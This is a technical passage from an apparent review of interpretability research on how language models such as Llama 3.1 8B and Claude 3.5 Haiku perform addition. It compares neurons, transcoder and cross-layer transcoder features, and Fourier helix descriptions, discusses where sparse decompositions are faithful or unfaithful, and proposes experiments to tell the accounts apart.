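| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski report 23.6% for addition without the 28 neurons, close to the original 24.1%. Reversing the sign of the neurons' activations reduced the figure further, to 3.0%. These interventions are more convincing than steering because they don't require unusually large activations.

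The 28 neurons are only part of the mechanism for addition. The model still solves almost a quarter of the additions without them, and it needs attention and other layers to bring the operands together and produce the answer. When only these 28 neurons remained active in this MLP, most of the extra errors involved two large operands. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods, which would help represent the size of the sum.

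### How the neurons form the sum

Each of the 28 neurons is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. On every circle, several neurons contribute arrows of different lengths and directions, which add up to an arrow that points towards the answer.

For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The period-5 neurons should produce an arrow at 144°, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and $360° \times 2/5 = 144°$. The period-10 neurons should produce an arrow at 72°. When Feucht and colleagues plotted the real activations for this prompt, the combined arrows pointed roughly in these directions.

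The neurons can do this because a gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. Suppose, as an idealization, that four neurons compute plain products for one period, with $w = 2\pi/T$:

| One reading | Other reading | What the neuron writes |
|---|---|---|
| $\cos wa$ | $\cos wb$ | Plus the cosine direction |
| $\sin wa$ | $\sin wb$ | Minus the cosine direction |
| $\sin wa$ | $\cos wb$ | Plus the sine direction |
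| $\cos wa$ | $\sin wb$ | Plus the sine direction |

By the trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm, their combined output is exactly the point for $a+b$. SiLU distorts each product because it suppresses negative gate readings, but a second neuron with the opposite gate can correct this, since

$$\text{SiLU}(g)\,u - \text{SiLU}(-g)\,u = g\,u$$

Eight neurons per period would therefore be enough for an exact rotation. Six of the 28 neurons have period 5, so Llama doesn't use exactly this arrangement.

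On the hours task, 17 of the 28 real neurons divided the inputs in this way, with the gate responding mainly to one input and the second reading mainly to the other. Feucht and colleagues call this a split pattern. The other 11 neurons had mixed patterns, in which both readings respond to both inputs.

One split neuron, no. 8887, looks as much like an entry in a lookup table as like part of a rotation. Its gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other reading responds when the offset leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. It therefore responds to "six hours after 15:00", much as a "_6 + _9" feature responds to that pair of digits. A complete table modulo 5 would need 25 such entries. With only six neurons, the layer's result has to depend on how strongly each one is active and on the sum of their outputs.

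Two neurons with period 2 distinguish even sums from odd ones. Feucht and colleagues describe no. 10297 as active for an even number plus an odd one, and no. 1712 as active only for two even numbers. A gated neuron can detect both kinds of even sum, even + even and odd + odd, but no. 1712 seems to detect only the first, which a transcoder feature could also detect in a single step. When the researchers removed just these two neurons, probability shifted from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

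The two readings separate cleanly only in the calendar and clock tasks. On plain addition, all 28 neurons had mixed patterns, which is consistent with DAS failing to separate the operands there. The evidence for multiplication is therefore weakest on plain addition, the task researchers use for operand plots.

### The transcoder features at the same layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these neurons with three transcoders for layer 18. They had trained one themselves, with 262,144 features, and took two, with 32,768 and 131,072 features, from the public collection LlamaScope. They selected features as Feucht and colleagues had selected neurons, by how much of each feature's decoder lies in the addition directions. At the same threshold of 0.4, they found 50 features in their own transcoder, 48 in the smaller LlamaScope transcoder and 87 in the larger one. These features write to circles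 with the same periods as those the neurons write to.

Many of them are what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.7 (or 0.6 in some of their tests). For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Since the researchers count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation, one neuron often corresponds to two features.

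In the larger LlamaScope transcoder, 63 of the 87 features, just over two per neuron, have decoders that match one of the 28 neurons with a similarity above 0.7. On a grid of operands from 1 to 99, the activation patterns of these features had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their neurons. On ordinary text, given one token where such a feature is active and one where it isn't, the matching neuron's activation identifies the token where the feature is active 92% of the time in the median case.

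Most of the selected features at this layer have operand plots much like those of neurons, so the transcoder's lookup tables are not simply the result of cutting smooth neuron patterns into unrelated entries. A correlation of 0.78 still leaves room for differences. The comparison covers only per-layer transcoders for Llama, so it can't show whether the "_6 + _9" feature in Haiku's cross-layer transcoder has a counterpart among Haiku's neurons.

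### The 24 features without a close match

The other 24 features in the larger LlamaScope transcoder write to the addition directions but match no single neuron closely. On ordinary text, the nearest neuron's activation identifies the right token only 69% of the time in the median case, where chance is 50%. Only 10 of the 24 are active on the addition grid. Their patterns on the grid are partly periodic, and Shabalin and Piotrowski could predict them from the activations of the 28 neurons, but only by using all 28.

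To test whether the features matter, the researchers subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output:

| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 24 other features | No noticeable change |
| The 63 features that match neurons | 75.2% |
| The same 63, subtracted twice | 43.7% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

Removing the 63 features reduces accuracy to about 75%. Removing the other 24 as well reduces it by a further 45 points, to 30.6%, and only ten of those 24 are active on the grid. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete transcoder training. The 45-point drop is inconsistent with that conclusion if it means that the 24 features contribute nothing.

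The results don't fit the idea that the 24 features are a small reserve of the same signal as the 63, letting the model work without either group but not without both. This assumes that accuracy depends only on how much of the signal remains. Subtracting the 24 at four times their normal strength had no noticeable effect, while subtracting the 63 once lowered accuracy by 19 points, so the 24 would have to carry less than a quarter as much signal as the 63. But removing both groups did more damage than subtracting the 63 twice, so the 24 would also have to carry more signal than the 63.

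If the figures are right, the two groups must interact in a more complicated way. For example, the 24 might support particular circles or problems that become vulnerable only when the 63 are missing. The discrepancy could also be a reporting error. The paper's main text says that removing neuron features reduced accuracy to 30.6%, but its appendix gives that figure for removing all 87 features and 75.2% for removing the 63.

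The 24 features could still be artefacts in a narrower sense. Their activations can be predicted from the neurons, so the transcoder may have split the neurons' work badly, leaving part of it in features that match no neuron. But those features would then carry part of the real computation, which a researcher would lose by dropping them from a graph. A useful control would be to remove the 63 together with 24 unrelated features of similar strength. If accuracy stayed near 75%, the unmatched features would clearly matter. Measuring the correct answer's logit as well as accuracy would show whether they have a small effect that doesn't change accuracy while the 63 are in place.

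### How far the pattern extends beyond addition

Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features in all 13 public transcoders they examined, mainly in the later layers. About two-thirds of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, neuron features made up 16% of the features in the larger LlamaScope transcoder but accounted for 59% of all feature activations.

Neuron features are also more reproducible. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. In transcoders with 262,144 features, about 14,200 were neuron features, and 89% of these had a close match in the other transcoder. Only about 3% of the non-neuron features did, and many non-neuron features had moved little from their random starting directions. If two runs on the same data produce different features, it is hard to argue that either set shows the model's own units.

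This result depends on the training method, though. With JumpReLU transcoders of the same size, about 67,000 features had a match in the second run but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 were stable without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these features represent.

They also compared Jacobians, which show how small changes in the input affect the output. At the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The neuron features alone gave the same value, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. A transcoder can therefore reproduce the MLP's output fairly well even though most of its features do little to capture how that output changes with the input. The researchers did not test whether the other features also fail to predict the effect of larger interventions,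 which Jacobians do not describe.

These findings raise the possibility of using neurons directly. For each token, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and set the others to zero. By itself this worked badly. They then trained a linear map to correct the remaining output, and compared the result with transcoders on two measures:

- **Reconstruction:** how closely the replacement reproduces the MLP's output. Transcoders did better.
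- **Output match:** how closely the model's next-token probabilities stay to the original when the replacement is in use, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The corrected neurons did better.

The researchers infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. That may be true, but the comparison favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same kind of correction.

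Results for circuits built from neurons are also mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found circuits of raw neurons that were, in some settings, as sparse and faithful as circuits of learned features. In their own attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, neurons left less of the computation to error nodes than one type of transcoder did, but more than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders.

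Transcoders have a clearer advantage in detecting specific combinations, such as the word pair "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best single unit for each of 1,500 word pairs and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. A "_6 + _9" feature also detects a specific combination, so a transcoder might have such a feature even where no single neuron detects that combination. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model itself represents the word pairs that its transcoder detects.

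## What the sparse decomposition distorts, and what the Fourier description leaves out

A transcoder can have a feature for a specific combination, such as "_6 + _9", even if no unit of the original model detects that combination. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, distinguishes two possible problems with such a feature. The transcoder may be unfaithful, reaching the right output through a different mechanism. Or it may describe the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated way, for example by approximating one smooth curve with many separate features. Olah is more worried about unfaithfulness, because a complicated description is harder to understand but doesn't mislead.

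### Features as pieces of a curve

Counting provides the best example of needless complication. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it sees only tokens. The paper reports ten features for this count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two or three are usually active together.

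They then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve within those directions. The ten features sit at intervals along the curve. Mixtures of neighbouring features reproduce the points in between, with slight kinks near the features themselves. Little precision is lost, since even 150 separate probes, one for each count, were typically off by about 5 characters. But a list of the ten features doesn't show that they lie on a curve, or in what order.

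The model also uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced only the activation's component in the six directions with the average for another count, Haiku changed where it broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for a small transformer trained on line breaking. Removing the counting directions had no effect early in training, but harmed performance more as the curve formed.

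The rough size features in Haiku's addition graph probably work in a similar way, since their ranges are broad and overlap. The exact last-digit features don't divide up the number circles this way. Whole numbers occupy only ten points on the circle with period 10, and each feature covers one of them, so there are no values between these points to approximate.

The complication appears when the model combines two operands. Each last digit is a point on its own circle, and the possible pairs form a ten-by-ten grid that wraps around in both directions. Covering that grid with exact features takes 100 table entries, whereas a rotation needs one rule. The table also doesn't show that 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 are neighbouring cases of the same rule. Gurnee and colleagues call this kind of added complexity a "complexity tax".

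Ameisen and colleagues leave the geometry behind the addition features to future work. An easy first check would be whether the decoders of Haiku's ten last-digit features lie in order around a circle. If they do, that would show that the two descriptions are compatible, but not which one the model computes with, because on-off features can also produce points on a circle.

Sparse features were still useful in the counting study. The researchers first tried probing and patching without a graph and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. With the graph, they found the right ones. Their features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features across several layers. The study is therefore good evidence about how features divide up a representation, but it doesn't test whether a transcoder imitates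 an MLP by the right mechanism.

### A transcoder that memorizes what the model computes

Olah built a small example in which the right mechanism is known. The layer to be imitated takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, which it can do with two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, unusually common, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that recognizes $p$ and writes $p$:

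$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This feature makes the description sparser because it handles $p$ by itself, where the correct solution needs three active features. The features for the first three coordinates shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$. But the original layer doesn't treat $p$ specially. If the third coordinate falls slightly, the original layer lowers only the third output, while the new feature lowers all three.

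Such features appeared when the input was repeated often and the sparsity penalty was strong. Olah could mostly remove them by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the two Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

The remedy also has problems. Transcoder features that have large weights but are barely active can partly defeat it. And if the model spreads each concept over several neurons, a perfect match would also copy side effects of that arrangement. Olah presents all of this as preliminary. There is some evidence of the same problem in real models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features which don't correspond to neurons match the MLP's Jacobian poorly. They also found that changes to training can make those features sparse combinations of neurons, with little loss in reconstruction quality.

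For addition, the sparsity penalty similarly favours narrow table entries over broad units in a transcoder. The analogy isn't exact, because a table can reduce the penalty even when no pair of digits is especially common.

Olah also describes a partial safeguard. A per-layer transcoder has to reproduce the model's output at every layer, so its mechanism can differ from the model's only within one layer at a time. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) weakens this safeguard, because a feature in an early layer can supply the output of a later layer even when no feature in that later layer is active.

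### How a cross-layer transcoder skips steps

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer transcoders run on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the original model, one MLP probably writes the Copenhagen direction, the next reads it and writes more of it, and so on. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) represents this in one step, because the decoders of its layer-1 features supply what each later layer would have added.

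The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives a graph that is easier to read, but it responds differently from the original model when an intervention changes an intermediate layer. If an intervention weakens the signal at layer 3, the original model's later layers have less to amplify. In the CLT, the activation at layer 1 already determines what the decoders write to those layers, so the intervention doesn't change it. The per-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The CLT's graph doesn't show this reinforcement.

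Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found that a CLT can skip genuine steps in the same way. They built a two-layer network by hand to check whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, where each input is +1 or −1. The first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

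and the second computes

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If both pairs differ, the four intermediate values add up to 2 and the answer is 1. If only one pair differs, they add up to 1 and the answer is 0.

The CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, with no active features in the second layer. Of its eight features in the first layer, four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1, and the other four each detected a pair that didn't differ. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table, while per-layer transcoders kept both steps.

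The CLT's sparsity penalty favors giving an early feature more decoders over activating more features later on, because it depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Suppose a feature writes to four layers, with a decoder of norm 1 for each. The concatenated vector has norm $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features, one in each layer, would have norms that add up to 4.

Lange and colleagues found signs of this in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In the CLT's graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the features' influence grew steadily with depth.

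The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, where the word "sell" follows a list of verbs. The per-layer graph combined features for forms of "sell" with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The list features were also active in a licence the researchers had invented, and suppressing them in the real one changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT, whose graph ran almost directly from the earliest layers to the answer, which suggests pure memorization.

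This evidence is weaker than the hand-built example because nobody knows what Gemma really does. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the extra step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. They suggest penalizing the length of each decoder separately, which would remove the penalty's bias toward features that write to many layers. But a researcher who replied to their post had tried a similar penalty on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

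In Haiku's addition graph, "_6 + _9" features feed "sum = _5" features, so the graph has clearly not collapsed into one step. A lookup-table feature could write the last digit of the sum to every later layer by itself, and the CLT's sparsity penalty does little to encourage separate "sum = _5" features, so their presence is mildly reassuring.

The layers at which CLT features appear are less reliable. The parallelogram constraint requires some intermediate step after the operands meet, but it doesn't require each later step to appear at the layer where the model carries it out. In GPT-J, the helix for the sum builds up over MLPs 14 to 18, and a CLT could represent this build-up as a single feature that reads from layer 14. Lange and colleagues propose checking such cases by removing only what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the layers are all adding to the same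 signal, but fail if a later layer transforms an intermediate result.

### How closely the replacement follows the original

Ameisen and colleagues measured their CLTs mainly on ordinary text:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same most likely next token as the original, 18-layer model | 50% |
| Normalized error in MLP outputs, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Normalized error in MLP outputs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
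| Agreement in direction one layer after a perturbation | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 |
| Correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |

The 50% figure makes the replacement model look worse than it is. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. It also measured the replacement model without the error terms that researchers add back when they draw a graph.

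The perturbation results are better evidence of whether the mechanism is right. One layer after a perturbation, the normalized squared error between the effects in the local replacement model and in the original was about 0.4. The match worsened over further layers, and the sizes of the effects could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is responsible. When a perturbation makes the residual stream larger, the original model divides by a larger number, but the local replacement model still divides by the old one.

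Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but they matched the effects of perturbations slightly less well in direction and worse in magnitude. A bigger transcoder may therefore not describe the mechanism more accurately.

The correlation of 0.72 is more encouraging. It comes from 20 prompts on which the researchers removed features one at a time. Effects in the graph predict effects in the original model, at least in rank order and over a few layers. But none of these figures was specific to addition, so we can't use them to judge how accurate the graph for 36 + 59 is.

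### Arithmetic inside attention

An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given. In "calc: a+b=", the operands are always in the same places, so it is fairly easy to see how the model could find them. The bigger risk is that attention does some of the arithmetic, as it can in small networks trained on modular addition. If attention did this in Haiku, the graph would show the multiplication only as an ordinary edge with a fixed weight.

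Haiku does calculate with attention when it breaks lines. It has to compare the number of characters so far, $i$, with the width of the line, $k$. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that twist the curve for one count until it lines up with the curve for the other, at a small offset $\varepsilon$. On a single circle, with $w = 2\pi/T$, the attention score would be

$$\cos(w(i+\varepsilon))\cos(wk) + \sin(w(i+\varepsilon))\sin(wk) = \cos(w(k-i-\varepsilon))$$

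which is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break. The real curves have more dimensions, but the principle is the same, and it amounts to subtraction. Different heads use different offsets, because one head by itself could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. With attention frozen, a graph would show that information arrived from the line break, but not the subtraction that brought it.

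Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a method for explaining attention scores. A score depends on the residual streams at two positions, the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which supplies it. If features $v_i$ are active at the query position with strength $a_i$, and features $v_j$ at the key position with strength $a_j$, the score is

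$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

plus terms for biases and errors. Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. These are the QK attributions, named after the query and key.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions explained much of the attention. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the attention scores at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names. They had to remove them in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. The addition interventions also froze attention, so they may have made some pathways look more essential than they are when the model can adjust.

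QK attributions have helped explain the subtraction in line breaking. Gurnee and colleagues found that the strongest pair combined a feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters with a feature for a current character count of 35 to 50. It is still unclear how Haiku's heads fetch the two numbers in a written sum, such as 36 and 59. Kamath and colleagues' examples of repeated names, antonyms and multiple-choice questions don't show how they do this.

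The method explains each attention score but doesn't directly explain how positions compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders at every layer, so the effects through MLPs are no longer linear. Keeping those effects linear was the main reason to use transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open-source library that still freezes attention in its graphs, and lists attention attribution as an important next step.

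Researchers could test how much this matters for addition by recording how strongly "=" attends to each operand on all 10,000 problems. If the attention weights hardly change between problems, freezing them loses little, but if they depend on the digits, the graph is missing part of the calculation.

### What grouping and strong steering can hide

Researchers group features by hand partly because individual features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. A group labelled "say during" would therefore combine many narrower features, chosen by someone who already knew what the group should mean.

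The addition diagram has the same weakness. The features in a box such as "~40 + ~50" vary in precision, which the label doesn't show. Other features respond to the sum modulo 25 or 50, and so carry information about both its last digit and its size. Anyone drawing two separate pathways has to assign these features to one of them or leave them out, and either choice makes the pathways look more separate than they are.

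Strong steering adds to the problem. In a graph for an acronym, suppressing a box with a single feature had little effect at −1 times its normal value, so the researchers had to use −5 times. They think their features capture only part of each mechanism, and a stronger push makes up for the missing part. That is plausible, but a feature that merely overlaps with the direction the model uses would also need a stronger push.

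The correlation of 0.72 came from removing single features, without grouping or amplification, so the graphs aren't just a product of those choices. A similar test on addition would be more convincing than the published interventions on 36 + 59. Researchers could remove addition features one at a time on many sums and compare the change in the answer's logit with the graph's prediction.

### What a helix fit assumes

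The Fourier description also depends on choices. Kantamneni and Tegmark started with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, tried combinations of one to four of them, and kept the combination with the largest average effect on the answer. Describing every possible pattern over the numbers 0 to 99 exactly would take 50 periods (100, 50, 33.3, 25 and so on down to 2). The helix uses four, which leaves out the circles with periods 20 and 50 in Llama 3.1 8B.

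The helix did better on addition than an equal number of PCA components. This is a demanding comparison, but PCA finds the directions in which the residual stream varies most, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter for the answer. The result shows that the helix was a good choice, but another set of nine functions might recover more of the real residual stream's effect.

Ameisen and colleagues point to features that may belong to the remainder. One promotes numbers that start with 9, and another promotes numbers that start with 95. Up to 999, the numbers starting with 9 are 9, 90 to 99, and 900 to 999. Each block is ten times as long as the one before, and a few waves can't reproduce such irregular spacing. For sums below 200, though, only 9 and 90 to 99 remain, and information about a number's size accounts for most of that pattern.

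It is unclear how much these features matter. Ameisen and colleagues list them among the important features in their graphs, but also found that features for written patterns have little influence on the answers to addition problems. They found these features in Haiku, while the detailed helix fits are for GPT-J.

Steering on the circles needed a tenfold amplification in Llama 3.1 8B, the same weakness as steering with features. Fourier methods also require a researcher to know which variable to look for. That is easy for numbers, but the counting study shows that researchers can fail to identify the variable even for a task as simple as breaking lines.

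Ameisen and colleagues don't reject the helix account. They describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock, and note that some have operand plots like those of the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves. They concede that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and that some of the less important, roughly periodic ones may be artefacts of a periodic representation. Both groups therefore accept that the model combines remainders with an estimate of size, but they differ over which units do this.

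### Experiments that could separate the two descriptions

Ordinary sums won't distinguish the sparse and Fourier descriptions, because last-digit features and waves can represent exactly the same remainders. Researchers need to put the model in a state that no ordinary operand produces, or test a transcoder on problems that were not in its training data.

One such test adapts a suggestion from a comment on Lange and colleagues' work, which was to run their toy CLT on inputs other than the 16 it was trained on. For addition, researchers could train a transcoder on an open model's sums but leave out every problem in which the operands end in 6 and 9. A transcoder that learns one feature per table entry would have no feature for 6 + 9, and should reconstruct the MLP's output poorly on 36 + 59. If it reconstructs the output well, it must have learned something more general than a table. Poor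 reconstruction would be harder to interpret, because the original model could have a table too.

Another test would place an operand between two digits. On the circle with period 10, a 6 is at 216° and a 7 is at 252°. Researchers could gradually move the ones digit of the first operand in 36 + 59 from 216° to 252°, while moving its position on the period-5 circle to match. If the model adds by rotation, the sum should move at the same rate from 180° to 216°, reaching 198° halfway. If it uses a table with exact entries, the sum should stay near 180° and then jump to 216° when the "_7 + _9" entry becomes active instead of "_6 + _9". Overlapping entries would give a smoother path with kinks, like the one in the counting study.

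This change would be worth making in both the original model and its transcoder. A smooth path in the original and a jump in the transcoder would be strong evidence that the transcoder had introduced the table. The main difficulty is that no whole number lies between 6 and 7, so either mechanism might behave oddly there.

A third possibility is to make the circles contradict one another. Researchers could reverse the parity of 36 on the period-2 circle and leave its other circles alone. If the model adds on each circle separately, only the parity of the sum should change. With every period counting equally, the scores would be:

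| Candidate answer | 94 | 95 | 96 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.12 | 4 | 1.12 | 3.81 |
| After the change | 3.12 | 2 | 3.12 | 1.81 |

The answer should move to 94 or 96, and 95 should fall well behind.

Exact last-digit features would respond differently. Suppose each feature's score is computed from the three short waves of the helix and is 0.6 for its own digit. Reversing the parity lowers the 6 feature's score to 0.40 and raises the scores of the 5 and 7 features to 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, none of the three would be active, and the model would lose the last digit. With a threshold of 0.3, all three would be active at about the same strength, and 95 would remain about as likely as 94 and 96.

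Feucht and colleagues came close to this test when they removed the two period-2 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, and their result is consistent with separate circles. But those neurons write the parity of the sum, so removing them affects the sum after the model has combined the operands. Reversing the parity of one operand before layer 18 would test the addition itself.
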